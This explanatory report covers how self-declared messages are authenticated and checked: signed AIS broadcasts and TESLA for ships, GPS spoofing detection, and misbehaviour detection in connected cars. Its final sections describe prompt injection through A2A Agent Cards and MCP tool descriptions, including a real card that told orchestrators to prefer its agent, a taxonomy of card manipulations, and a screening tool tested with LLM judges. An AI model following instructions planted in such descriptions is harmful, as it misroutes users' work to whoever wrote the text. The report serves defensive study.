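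The time also protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine signed message and broadcasts it again later. The signature on the recording is still valid, but the time is old, so the receiver can reject the message. The signature has to cover the time as well as the AIS message, because otherwise a forger could put a new time on an old recording.

### The September 2024 trial

*Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) describes a trial in which GLA researchers used the scheme to protect a virtual buoy, which exists only as an AIS broadcast and a symbol on ships' electronic charts. Crews can check another ship's reported position by eye or radar, but a virtual buoy has no physical object to check. Crews also do not normally know where the genuine transmitter is, so they cannot use the direction of the radio signal to verify the broadcast.

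The researchers broadcast from their laboratory next to the Port of Felixstowe, one of the UK's largest container ports, where the AIS channels are busy. The lighthouse vessel *Alert* received the broadcasts both on its own AIS unit and electronic chart and on an experimental receiver with a laptop that could verify signatures.

The genuine broadcast described a north cardinal mark, which means that ships should pass to the north of it. Both systems displayed it correctly, which showed that the signed broadcast worked with existing equipment. The researchers then sent a false, unsigned version that described the buoy as a south cardinal mark. A crew that believed it would have passed the buoy on the wrong side. The ship's own equipment immediately replaced the genuine mark with the false one. The experimental receiver labelled the genuine message as verified, left the false one unverified,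 and kept the north mark on its chart.

This is good evidence that the method works over the air with real equipment, but the test was easy in two respects. The researchers had installed the public key on the receiving laptop beforehand, so they did not test how a ship would get the keys of every station on its route. They also knew that the buoy's owner signed its broadcasts. In ordinary traffic, an unsigned message might come from a forger, an honest ship with old equipment, or a station whose signature got lost on the way. A receiver can safely reject an unsigned message only if it knows the sender always signs. Even then, a lost signature would make a genuine buoy look suspicious until the next broadcast, typically three minutes later.

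### Publishing the key afterwards

TESLA (timed efficient stream loss-tolerant authentication) lets one signature protect a long series of messages, even if some of them get lost. The sender attaches a short tag to each message, computed from the message and a secret key. Only the sender has the key at first, so receivers can't check the tag until the sender publishes the key a few seconds later.

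Receivers also need to know that the published key is genuine. For this, TESLA uses a chain of keys and a one-way function, F, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a shore station wants three keys. It picks K3 at random and works backwards:

K2 = F(K3), K1 = F(K2), K0 = F(K1)

The station signs K0 with an ordinary digital signature and broadcasts it. It then uses the other keys in the opposite order from the one in which it made them. With a new key every ten seconds, starting at noon, the schedule looks like this:

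| When the station sends a message | Key used for the tag | When the station publishes that key |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:10 | K1 | 12:00:10 |
| 12:00:10 to 12:00:20 | K2 | 12:00:20 |
| 12:00:20 to 12:00:30 | K3 | 12:00:30 |

Say a ship receives a message at 12:00:04. It stores the message and waits. At 12:00:10 it receives K1 and computes F(K1). If the result is K0, which the station signed, then K1 must be genuine, because nobody else could have worked backwards from K0 to find it. The ship then uses K1 to recompute the message's tag, and accepts the message if the two tags match. (The full protocol runs each key through a second one-way function before using it for tags.)

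If the ship misses the broadcast of K1, it can wait for K2 and compute K1 from it, since K1 = F(K2). A lost key therefore only delays verification, and a lost message does not affect the others.

The method works only if the ship knows the time accurately enough to tell whether a message arrived before the station published the key. From 12:00:10 everyone has K1, including any forger, so the ship must reject any message tagged with K1 that arrives after that. Ships usually get the time from satellite navigation, which is subject to the interference described in the previous section. Wimpenny and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on a ship's clock could break TESLA. They treat a secure source of time as a requirement and leave it to others to provide one.

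The delay is unimportant for a buoy that broadcasts every three minutes, but it could matter when another ship turns at close range, because a ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 100 metres in ten seconds. Keys can change faster than in this example, and Lepore (2026), in slides on a prototype of TESLA for VDES, reports a delay of three to six seconds. With 500 vessels, the prototype used less than 1 percent of processor capacity, compared with more than 200 percent for ordinary signatures. The software was in Python, which is slow for this kind of work, so a faster implementation might narrow the gap.

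### How much space TESLA saves

Wimpenny and colleagues propose 32-bit tags, plus a 128-bit key every ten seconds. How much this saves over a 512-bit signature on every message depends on the channel, because each tag still travels in its own slot, with a label that links it to its message. If a slot can hold a whole signature, using a shorter tag saves no space on the channel.

They worked through an example of a shore station that sends 44 messages a minute, including buoy reports, weather data and corrections to satellite positions. They also considered signatures designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break ECDSA. They used FALCON, whose signatures are 5,328 bits long, about ten times the length of ECDSA's. The table shows how many VDES slots the station would fill each minute.

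| Channel | Type of cryptography | A signature on every message | TESLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (25 kHz) | Current | 132 | 50 |
| Wide (100 kHz) | Current | 44 | 50 |
| Narrow (25 kHz) | Quantum-resistant | 880 | 100 |
| Wide (100 kHz), standard setting | Quantum-resistant | 176 | 50 |
| Wide (100 kHz), highest-capacity setting | Quantum-resistant | 44 | 50 |

On a wide channel with current cryptography, ordinary signatures are slightly better than TESLA, and they avoid its delay and its dependence on clocks. TESLA is clearly better on narrow channels, and also on the standard wide channel if the signatures have to resist quantum computers. The highest-capacity setting fits even a FALCON signature into one slot, but it permits only half the transmission power.

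The narrow-channel figures understate how much capacity ordinary signatures take up. Under the VDES rules, a station that often sends data too long for one slot has to reserve a block of 375 slots a minute, whether or not it fills them. A station that needs the 132 slots in the first row would therefore have to reserve 375. For the quantum-resistant signatures in the third row, it would need three blocks, or half of one narrow channel's capacity. With TESLA, it would need one block in that case.

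### Two modes for quiet and busy waters

Wimpenny and colleagues propose using both methods. By default, every sender would sign every message. In busy waters, a shore station could switch its area to a low-overhead mode, in which it uses TESLA to authenticate its own messages to ships. The instruction to switch would also need to be authenticated.

In the low-overhead mode, ships would not normally sign their messages. The shore station could order a particular ship to sign its next message. It could also monitor the traffic and broadcast a summary every minute of which messages it had classified as genuine and which as false.

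This is a sensible way to save space, but it removes signatures from ships' own declarations where ships are closest together. Ships would have to trust the shore station's judgement of which messages were genuine, which would arrive up to a minute or so after the messages. The proposal works best for information from the shore, such as virtual buoys. It does much less about the false ships and false positions that caused trouble near Hormuz, because those came from ships or from people pretending to be ships.

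### Satellites, aircraft and cars

Satellite navigation already uses TESLA. Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS, adds tags to the data that its satellites broadcast about their orbits and clocks, and publishes the keys later. The EU declared this authentication service operational in July 2025. TESLA suits Galileo because a small number of satellites send a steady stream of data to an unlimited number of receivers. The ageing GPS-only receivers on many ships do not support the service, so they cannot benefit from it.

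Aviation is further behind. *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) notes that many airspaces require ADS-B, the aviation counterpart of AIS, and that its messages are relatively easy to spoof. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. It is dated 30 July 2026, expires in January 2027 unless renewed, and is intended for publication as information, not as a standard. Space is even tighter than at sea, since a standard ADS-B position message is 112 bits long and a 512-bit signature would be more than four times that length.

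Road vehicles have more bandwidth, so they can sign each message and send a certificate with it. Cars that use this technology broadcast their position and speed several times a second to warn others nearby. A certificate that lasted for years would let anyone follow a car by its key, so the cars switch between short-lived certificates that do not name the owner. Under the American design, a car has about 20 certificates for each week. Short lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen key, because its certificate soon expires even if other cars never receive notice of the theft. Since about 2020, Volkswagen has sold cars in Europe that exchange signed messages, but most cars on the road do not.

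Ships have less need for anonymous certificates, since the purpose of AIS is to identify them. In 2015, Hall and others proposed adapting the vehicle standard to AIS and encrypting some of the data for privacy. Wimpenny and colleagues, who describe the proposal, reject routine encryption because it might stop legitimate users from reading the messages. The proposal would also have required a new AIS standard.

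### What the rules require of ships

IALA, the intergovernmental organisation for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation, now has a guideline for signing VDES messages. Its *Guidelines* lists this as G1192, *VDES Authentication*, dated 13 June 2025. The GLA's researchers say that their technique informed the guideline and that the draft identified virtual buoys as a primary use. The guideline is not binding. According to IALA's *Technical Documents Catalogue* (2026), even its standards, which rank above its guidelines, are non-mandatory.

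The technical standard for VDES radios also covers signatures. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, approved a new version in February 2026. *Technical characteristics for VHF data exchange system in the maritime mobile service* (2026) recommends that VDES "should be able to verify digital signatures" and help to authenticate AIS messages. That clause does not recommend that ships sign anything.

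The IMO decides what ships must carry. In May 2026, its Maritime Safety Committee unanimously adopted amendments that bring VDES into the main treaty on ship safety, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The amendments take effect on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object before July 2027. They allow ships to carry VDES instead of AIS but don't require it, according to *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by the ship certification company DNV. A ship can still comply by keeping its present AIS unit, which cannot read the signatures.

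VDES is designed to make ship tracking more secure by adding authentication, as MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports, but the amendments alone will not achieve this. Receivers can require signatures only when most genuine senders provide them, and a shipowner has little reason to pay for signing while most other ships cannot check the signatures. Shore authorities are better placed to start because they control their own virtual buoys and can sign all of them. A ship with the right receiver would then benefit immediately, even if no other ship had upgraded. IALA already recommends that authorities plan to upgrade their shore stations from AIS to VDES.

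Tracking websites would need changes too. The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 probably entered the pooled data without a radio transmission. Signatures would help in such cases only if the stations that feed these websites also collected the VDES messages and passed on the signatures, and if the websites had a record of which ships sign their broadcasts.

### What a valid signature leaves open

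A thief with a ship's secret key can sign messages that pass every check. The issuer usually responds by revoking the certificate and telling everyone, but ships often have poor connections at sea. Wimpenny and colleagues suggest that a ship could download the public keys of all the shore stations on its route before leaving port. This saves radio capacity, but if someone steals a station's key after the ship has left, the ship may keep accepting messages signed with that key until word of the theft arrives. Short-lived certificates would limit that period, but ships and stations would have to obtain new ones regularly.

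The owner of a key can also sign false messages, and the operator of the *Danube* could have signed the tanker's false position. The signature would at least have shown that the message was signed with the *Danube*'s key, making it harder for the operator to blame an outsider for inventing the track.

Even if the broadcast had been signed, the operator could have blamed satellite interference, because an honest crew whose receiver gave a false position would have signed that position too. A signed false position near Hormuz is therefore weak evidence that the crew lied.

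Authenticating the satellite data would make only some of this interference harder. An attacker can still record genuine satellite signals and rebroadcast them later. The tags remain correct because the data are unaltered, but a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, so the delay can give it a false position. According to Wimpenny and colleagues, a receiver can detect such a replay if it has a trusted clock that does not depend on the satellites.

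## Checking a claim against independent evidence

To find out whether a message is true, even a signed one, a receiver needs to compare it with other evidence, such as the ship's earlier reports, a radar echo, where the signal came from or what other observers report.

### Physical plausibility

The cheapest check uses only the sender's own messages. Suppose a cargo ship reports one position at 12:00 and another, 20 nautical miles away, at 12:10. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the implied speed is:

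20 nautical miles ÷ 1/6 hour = 120 knots

The implied speed is four times the 30-knot threshold in the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 016 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), so either one of the positions is wrong or two ships are using the same identity number, but the check does not show which.

Suppose a tanker lies at anchor while its broadcasts show it moving two nautical miles every ten minutes. Each pair of reports implies 12 knots, an ordinary speed for a tanker, so a speed check would not catch the false voyage. In the falsified port calls at Khor al Zubair, tankers likewise appeared to sail in normally.

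*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) applied a more elaborate version to more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Its software flagged any position on land, any speed above 60 knots (some patrol craft exceed 40), and any position more than five kilometres from the one it had predicted. It made each prediction by assuming that the ship would hold its speed and course, and corrected the estimate after each report. A ship counted as anomalous only if at least 70 percent of its reports over half an hour failed a test, and 2,663 ships met that threshold.

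The researchers then looked for places where several ships had appeared to behave impossibly at the same time. They found 31, and judged the evidence for GPS spoofing strong in at least 22. One was in the Red Sea near Sudan, at the spot where the *MSC Antonia* ran aground about five months later.

False alarms seem to be rare. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software typically flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of ships, and never more than 1 percent. The number of missed cases is unknown, because nobody has a record of where all the ships really were. The method also ignores small shifts, short episodes and anything that affects only one ship, so it would discard a case like the tanker *Danube*, even if it detected something odd in the track.

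### Radar, sight and satellite images

A crew can detect a plausible false AIS track by checking whether the ship is there. *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), guidance from the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that attackers near Hormuz have placed false AIS ships close to a real ship's course to make it turn or change speed. The guidance advises crews to put radar and their own eyes ahead of AIS. If AIS shows a large tanker two miles ahead and radar shows nothing there, the tanker is probably not there.

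Crews can check their own position in a similar way, without relying on satellite navigation. They can measure the radar distance to a headland, take a compass bearing on a lighthouse, or compare the depth under the hull with the chart.

Satellite images allow the same comparison beyond the horizon. They exposed the false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 and the *Danube*'s false anchorage. But an image shows only the moment the satellite passed, and analysts usually study it later, too late for a crew deciding whether to turn.

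### Locating the transmitter

A radio signal comes from the sender's actual location, whatever position the message claims. The simplest test is whether the receiver could have heard a transmitter at the claimed position. *VeReMi* (2018), a set of simulated vehicle messages for comparing detection methods, came with an evaluation of this test. The same reasoning casts doubt on the false report of a warship near Kiel, because the station that supposedly received it was far away in Poland.

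Several receivers with synchronised clocks can do better by comparing when the same message reaches each of them. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if station A receives a message ten microseconds before station B, the transmitter is about three kilometres closer to A. That places the transmitter on a curve, and a third station usually narrows it to a point. The method needs several stations within range of the same ship, and Raymaker and colleagues note that the dense coverage used to check aircraft this way is unavailable at sea.

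Stored AIS data also cannot show where a GPS spoofer is, because they contain the position each ship's receiver calculated, not the satellite signals it received.

### Claims with nothing to compare

In the lighthouse authorities' trial, there was no physical buoy to check the virtual buoy's broadcast against. There is also nothing to check a ship's declared destination against until the ship arrives, and by then other people may have acted on it.

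Connected cars face a similar difficulty. Another car's message is most useful when it describes something hidden from the receiving car, such as a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. But the receiving car then cannot use its own sensors to confirm the message.

### Cars with valid certificates and false data

Researchers have studied false claims from authenticated senders most closely in connected vehicles. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes, for example, that a car with tampered sensors can send false data under a valid certificate.

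In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), Gaber, Wahid and colleagues simulated what could happen if cars acted on false messages from other cars. The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false messages and 150 others adjusted their speed based on the messages they received. There were 105 collisions when the false messages misreported speed and motion, compared with 66 when no vehicle sent false messages. In one case, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 46 metres per second (about 166 km/h). The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later.

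The other kinds of false message led to between 60 and 76 collisions. The researchers ran each case only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. Even in the worst case, only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car acting on a false message at the time. The researchers had switched off the simulator's usual safe-distance check while cars were following commands based on messages, and nothing screened the messages. The study therefore shows how false data can cause a crash, but it does not estimate how often real cars would crash.

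Misbehaviour detection software screens messages from authenticated senders. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) describes two ways to judge a message's content. Plausibility checks compare the message with a model of how vehicles move. They work even when most senders are dishonest, but their accuracy depends on the model. Consistency checks compare messages from several senders, for instance by comparing a car's reported speed with the average on that stretch of road.

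A simple plausibility check could have exposed the stationary car, because its position would not have changed as its reported speed implied. But the *VeReMi* evaluation found that different checks detect different lies. A sender who knows the checks can write false messages that pass them, according to *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020). Honest senders fail checks too, so *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) recommends looking for a pattern of failures before concluding that a sender is misbehaving.

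Newer detectors learn from examples. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a detector on VeReMi messages and removed some of the data to imitate faulty sensors and lost transmissions. The table shows the results with 20 percent of values missing at random. The F-score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of false messages detected, and a perfect score is 1.

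| What the false sender did | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated one fixed position | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Sent random positions | 0.92 | 0.86 |

An accuracy of 0.82 means the detector misjudged 18 of every 100 samples. The two scores in the first row can both be right only if more than half of the test samples were false. False messages would presumably be much rarer on a real road, so a larger share of the alarms would be mistaken.

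The detector was also highly vulnerable to attackers who exploited the gaps in the data. Other published scores may be inflated too. In *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) built a new set of test messages and found its attacks harder to detect than those in an earlier extension of VeReMi.

### Fabricated data in shared perception

Some experimental cars share what their sensors detect, so that each car has a fuller picture of the road. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) proposed a defence in which each car also sends a map that marks each area as occupied, free or hidden from its sensors. If one car marks a spot as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is faulty or sending false data. The software then treats that spot as unknown.

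Checking a claim against independent evidence works best against large lies, such as an invented car on an empty road. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested much smaller lies. A car with a valid identity made a real vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position. The false outline still overlapped most of the real one, so the maps hardly differed. But a series of these shifts could make the vehicle appear to be drifting into the next lane.

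The researchers set each defence to raise a false alarm in 5 percent of honest cases. The earlier defences detected at most about 13 percent of these attacks, and several detected only 5 to 8 percent, hardly better than random alarms. A new defence, which examined only the objects that mattered to the car's next move, detected 58 to 84 percent in simulated data and 49 to 53 percent in data from real roads.

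The tests also included 22 runs in which a simulated car could react. The car braked needlessly on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average. In 4 of the other 10, the attack hid a real obstruction well enough to delay braking. The new defence raised an alarm in all 22.

That perfect score applies to only one form of the attack. In separate tests on single moments, the new defence detected only 9 to 15 percent of a weaker form, which succeeded less often but still worked in 42 to 68 percent of simulated cases. The false-alarm rate is also high for a system that runs continuously. Cars share this data at least ten times a second, so if the software judged each moment separately, a 5 percent rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds for each object it checked.

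### A ship's AI given false contacts

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested cross-checking on software that helps a remote operator understand what is around an uncrewed vessel. They used AIS, radar and camera data that the University of Plymouth's vessel *Bauza* collected off the English coast. An AI model for each source detected nearby ships and gave each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The cross-checking software raised the score if the sources agreed about a ship's position, and lowered it if an expected match was missing or the radar echo was the wrong size for the ship that AIS described.

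The researchers added false AIS and radar contacts to the scenes, with 100 examples for each number of contacts. The table shows the average error in the confidence scores. Since none of the added ships existed, the right score was zero.

| False contacts in a scene | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Cross-checking eliminated the error for a single false contact but reduced it only modestly for three or five. Walter and colleagues suggest that the software works better with more contacts because it has more to compare. That fits the small improvement from three to five, but not why results were much worse with three than with one. A more likely explanation is that a false AIS contact and a false radar contact sometimes appeared to confirm each other.

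The software only displays scores to an operator, so the experiment does not show whether false contacts would have made an autonomous ship change course.

### What checking costs

On a ship, checking mainly takes up the crew's time. For a passage through Hormuz, BIMCO recommends an additional officer on the bridge where practicable, a dedicated lookout or radar plotter day and night, and a position fix without satellite navigation at least every six minutes. This work can tire the crew, and BIMCO warns that fatigue makes every other hazard worse.

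Software can check a claim with little computation, and the new defence for shared perception took less than five milliseconds each time. Mistakes are a bigger problem. A car that brakes at every suspicious message may be hit from behind, while one that ignores other cars' messages whenever it is unsure misses warnings about things it cannot see.

### When observers share a source

Agreement between observers is persuasive only if they could have been wrong separately. If three observers each err 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three are wrong at once is:

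0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If all three copy the same source, and that source is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance is still 10 percent.

Position reports from different ships are not independent if the ships all rely on GPS. *Faked signals, real risks*, by Wheatley, Solis and Saxena, reports that at least 76 ships appeared on AIS near the Iranian port of Asalouyeh in June 2025. They included tankers, container ships and tugs, and some appeared to be berthed inland. One that appeared on land, the *Gem No. 5*, later loaded crude at an Iraqi terminal. The number of ships reporting from Asalouyeh was little reason to believe they were there, because one source of interference could have affected them all.

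A second GPS receiver on the same ship may not help either. BIMCO's listed signs of spoofing include several receivers showing the same wrong position. Raymaker and colleagues used the same idea to look for ships with matching errors. The ships in a typical cluster sailed under about 30 different flags, so they were unlikely to have coordinated a lie, and outside interference was the better explanation.

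Majority votes have the same weakness. *CATS* (2025) proposes a trust system for connected vehicles in which cars compare each message with the majority view. In simulations of Berlin and Boston, the system let through fewer bad messages and rejected fewer good ones than an older reputation system, largely because of this comparison. The comparison helps against scattered liars, but not if most cars have the same wrong data or if one party poses as many independent participants (a Sybil attack).

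Even a true message can pass on the effect of a lie. In the traffic simulation by Gaber and colleagues, a stationary car falsely reported that it was accelerating, and the car behind began to move. The second car then truthfully reported that it was moving, which prompted a third to set off.

The remedy is to add a source that fails for different reasons. Zak Kassas, an engineer at Ohio State University, told Scientific American about navigating by signals not intended for navigation, such as those from mobile-phone masts and Starlink satellites. In a US military exercise in the Mojave Desert, his team used signals from phone masts to navigate a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres during deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres.

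## How AI agents advertise themselves to other agents

An Agent Card can contain thousands of characters of ordinary language, far more than a ship's AIS message can hold, and the orchestrator's model reads this text before choosing an agent.

A2A has gathered support quickly. In June 2025, Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reports that more than 150 organisations support it.

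### One exchange from start to finish

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample card for a route-planning agent from a fictional company, Example Geo Services. A user might ask an orchestrator for a driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

The company has published the card at a fixed path on its website, where any program that knows the domain can fetch it. The orchestrator might instead find the card in a catalogue or use an address that its owner entered in advance. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working paper on internet standards, notes that an agent can also look for others mid-task, when it discovers that it needs help. In that case, probably nobody on the user's side has seen the card. A2A has no standard registry, so an organisation that wants a vetted list has to build or buy one, according to Ghumare.

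The orchestrator downloads the card and usually keeps a copy, as the specification recommends, because cards change less often than clients need them. This saves time, but the orchestrator may act on a description that the company has since corrected.

Next, the orchestrator's software builds a prompt for its language model. In the system that Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes, the prompt contains the orchestrator's standing instructions, the user's request, the full text of every stored card and a list of available tools. The software then uses the model to choose which agent should handle the request and what steps to take.

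The model compares the request with the skills on each card. The route planner's card lists two skills, finding driving routes (with options such as avoiding tolls) and drawing custom maps. A2A does not define what skills mean, so two companies can describe the same skill in different words. Matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a language model or a table that the developer writes by hand.

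Once the model has chosen the route planner, ordinary software goes through the card's list of addresses, picks the first one with a connection type it supports, and sends the user's request there. The card therefore determines both whether the route planner gets the request and which address the request goes to.

The specification requires the remote agent to authenticate every request according to its own stated rules, but only recommends that the orchestrator check the certificate of the server it connects to. Even if the orchestrator does, an ordinary web certificate shows only that the server controls the domain, not that the domain belongs to Example Geo Services.

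The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task with a number and a status, such as "working" or "completed", and returns the route later. A2A agents do not show one another their models, tools or plans. A "completed" status is therefore another self-declaration by the remote agent, and the orchestrator has to check for itself whether the route avoids tolls.

A remote agent can also pause a task to ask for authorisation, for example to use another service, and explain the request in its own words. The orchestrator can agree, refuse, or pass the request up to whoever gave it the task. Ghumare points out that the pause does not authorise anything. However, the explanation is again unverified text that a model may act on.

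### What an Agent Card contains

The table covers all 14 fields in version 1.0. The last column shows which checks the protocol provides for. An organisation can add its own checks.

| Field | Required? | Free text? | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Skills, each with a name, description and keywords | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Provider's name and website | No | Yes | Nobody, unless the card has a signature and the client knows whose key made it |
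| Addresses and connection types | Yes | No | The client discovers whether they work, and should check the server's certificate |
| Connection features, such as live updates | Yes | No | The client discovers whether they work |
| Input formats and output formats (two fields) | Yes | No | The client discovers whether they work |
| Version of the agent | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Login methods and login requirements (two fields) | No | No | The remote agent enforces them |
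| Signatures | No | No | The client, if its developer has set this up |
| Links to documentation and an icon (two fields) | No | No | Nobody |

Nobody checks the fields that matter most to the model's choice. A false description does not soon cause an error the way a wrong address or format does. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) says A2A is exposed to forged metadata because it has no central verification or enforced chain of trust.

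Skills are also loosely defined. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, calls skills largely descriptive and defines them as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at". Each skill can include sample requests. Ghumare considers these closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work.

The orchestrator may not receive some of the information that could help it check an agent's card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card that keeps the name, description, addresses, version and skills but leaves out the provider and the signatures. Software that has only the trimmed card cannot verify who published the original.

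An agent can also offer an extended card to clients that log in. This card may list more skills than the public one, and different clients may receive different versions. So a reviewer who approved the public card may not have seen the text that the orchestrator's model reads.

### Text that informs and text that instructs

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the cards from unfamiliar agents as one stream of text, and has to work out from the wording what each part is for. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

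Prompt injection means putting text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

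The same field of an Agent Card can therefore hold both information about the agent, such as a sentence about toll-free routes, and text that may instruct the model, such as a sentence about which agent it ought to choose. A ship's free text does not instruct other ships' equipment in this way. A name such as *Opium Cargo* might puzzle an officer, but the display shows it only as a label.

Developers can mark the text of an agent's card as untrusted, which may help, but the marking is only more text in the same prompt. Deleting the descriptions would leave the model with little basis for telling a route planner from a translator. Cards are meant to influence which agent the model chooses, so there is no clear line between honest advertising and manipulation.

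### Tool listings and the names of web crawlers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI agents to tools, such as a program that searches a database. Each tool comes with a description for the model to read. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists manipulated descriptions as a threat to both protocols. With MCP, they can affect how a model uses a tool as well as which tool it picks.

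Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide the manipulation of Agent Cards into ten kinds and conclude that eight carry over directly to MCP. They add that the harm could be greater there because people install some MCP tools as software packages, some tools run with privileges on the user's own computer, and a tool list can change during a session. A check made when the session starts would miss text that arrives later.

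Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies, also identify themselves by sending a software name with each request to a website. The sender can put any name there. Websites use these names to decide which crawlers to admit, so a false name can get a crawler in or shift the blame for its behaviour. An AI agent that operates an ordinary browser may send that browser's usual name, which does not reveal that software is making the choices. Websites usually check the name against a list rather than asking a language model to interpret it, so a false name can mislead them but cannot give them new instructions.

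### What the public cards contained

*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) discussed the threat of forged cards in April 2025, the month of the protocol's release. To see what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million domains from a public index of the web and found a valid card on about one in 116,000.

The total of 310 is probably an undercount even of public agents. The researchers probed registered domains, so they may have missed agents on subdomains, where the specification's sample agent is. They also discarded any card that lacked one of the eight fields that version 1.0 requires. One of those fields is a list of addresses. Earlier versions had a single address instead, so older cards would probably have failed this test.

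Two people read all 310 cards independently and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, and all ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussion, they labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The only malicious card in the survey advertised an agent for cryptocurrency analysis. Along with ordinary marketing text, it included an instruction to recommend the agent above others. The survey does not report that any orchestrator followed the instruction or that anyone lost money. The card was therefore an overreaching advertisement, and the survey is not evidence that criminals were already using public cards to steal data or money.

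The researchers sorted the ten kinds of manipulation into three groups by their main purpose:

- *Manipulating selection* includes hidden instructions to the orchestrator, inflated claims that push an agent up the ranking, and text aimed at automated security checkers.
- *Misrepresenting capabilities* includes false or exaggerated skills, skills that have nothing to do with the agent's stated purpose, and sets of skills that look harmless separately but are risky together.
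- *Evading detection* includes disguised characters, large amounts of irrelevant text, misleading addresses, and missing or contradictory information.

Someone who breaks into a legitimate company's website can replace its agent card, and an orchestrator with a list of approved domains would still accept the new one. The card's text therefore needs checking again whenever it changes, even if the card comes from a known company.

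### Screening cards before a model uses them

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, which screens a card before the orchestrator's model can act on it. It first checks the format and discards any card that lacks a required field.

It then applies fixed rules that add points for each warning sign, such as commands, superlatives, hidden characters, suspicious addresses and skills that do not match the agent's description. A total below 3 counts as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious, and 8 or more as malicious. The rules do not use a language model, so instructions written on a card cannot override them. But they cannot reliably detect whether a claim is deceptive in context.

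SECCARD uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge receives the parts of an agent's card that could influence an orchestrator, placed between markers that label them as untrusted, and returns one of three verdicts. It has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it cannot make it send an email or alter a file, but the card could still obtain a favourable verdict.

The researchers tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards, where they counted both suspicious and malicious cards as untrustworthy. For the second, they made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign real cards, one for every kind of manipulation. The third was 260 manipulative cards that the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch.

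In the table, recall is the share of bad cards the judge flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign cards it flagged. The synthetic set has no false-alarm rate because it contained no benign cards. These results are for the judges without the fixed rules.

| Judge | Real cards: recall | Real cards: false alarms | Altered cards: recall | Unaltered originals: false alarms | Synthetic cards: recall |
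|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
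| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

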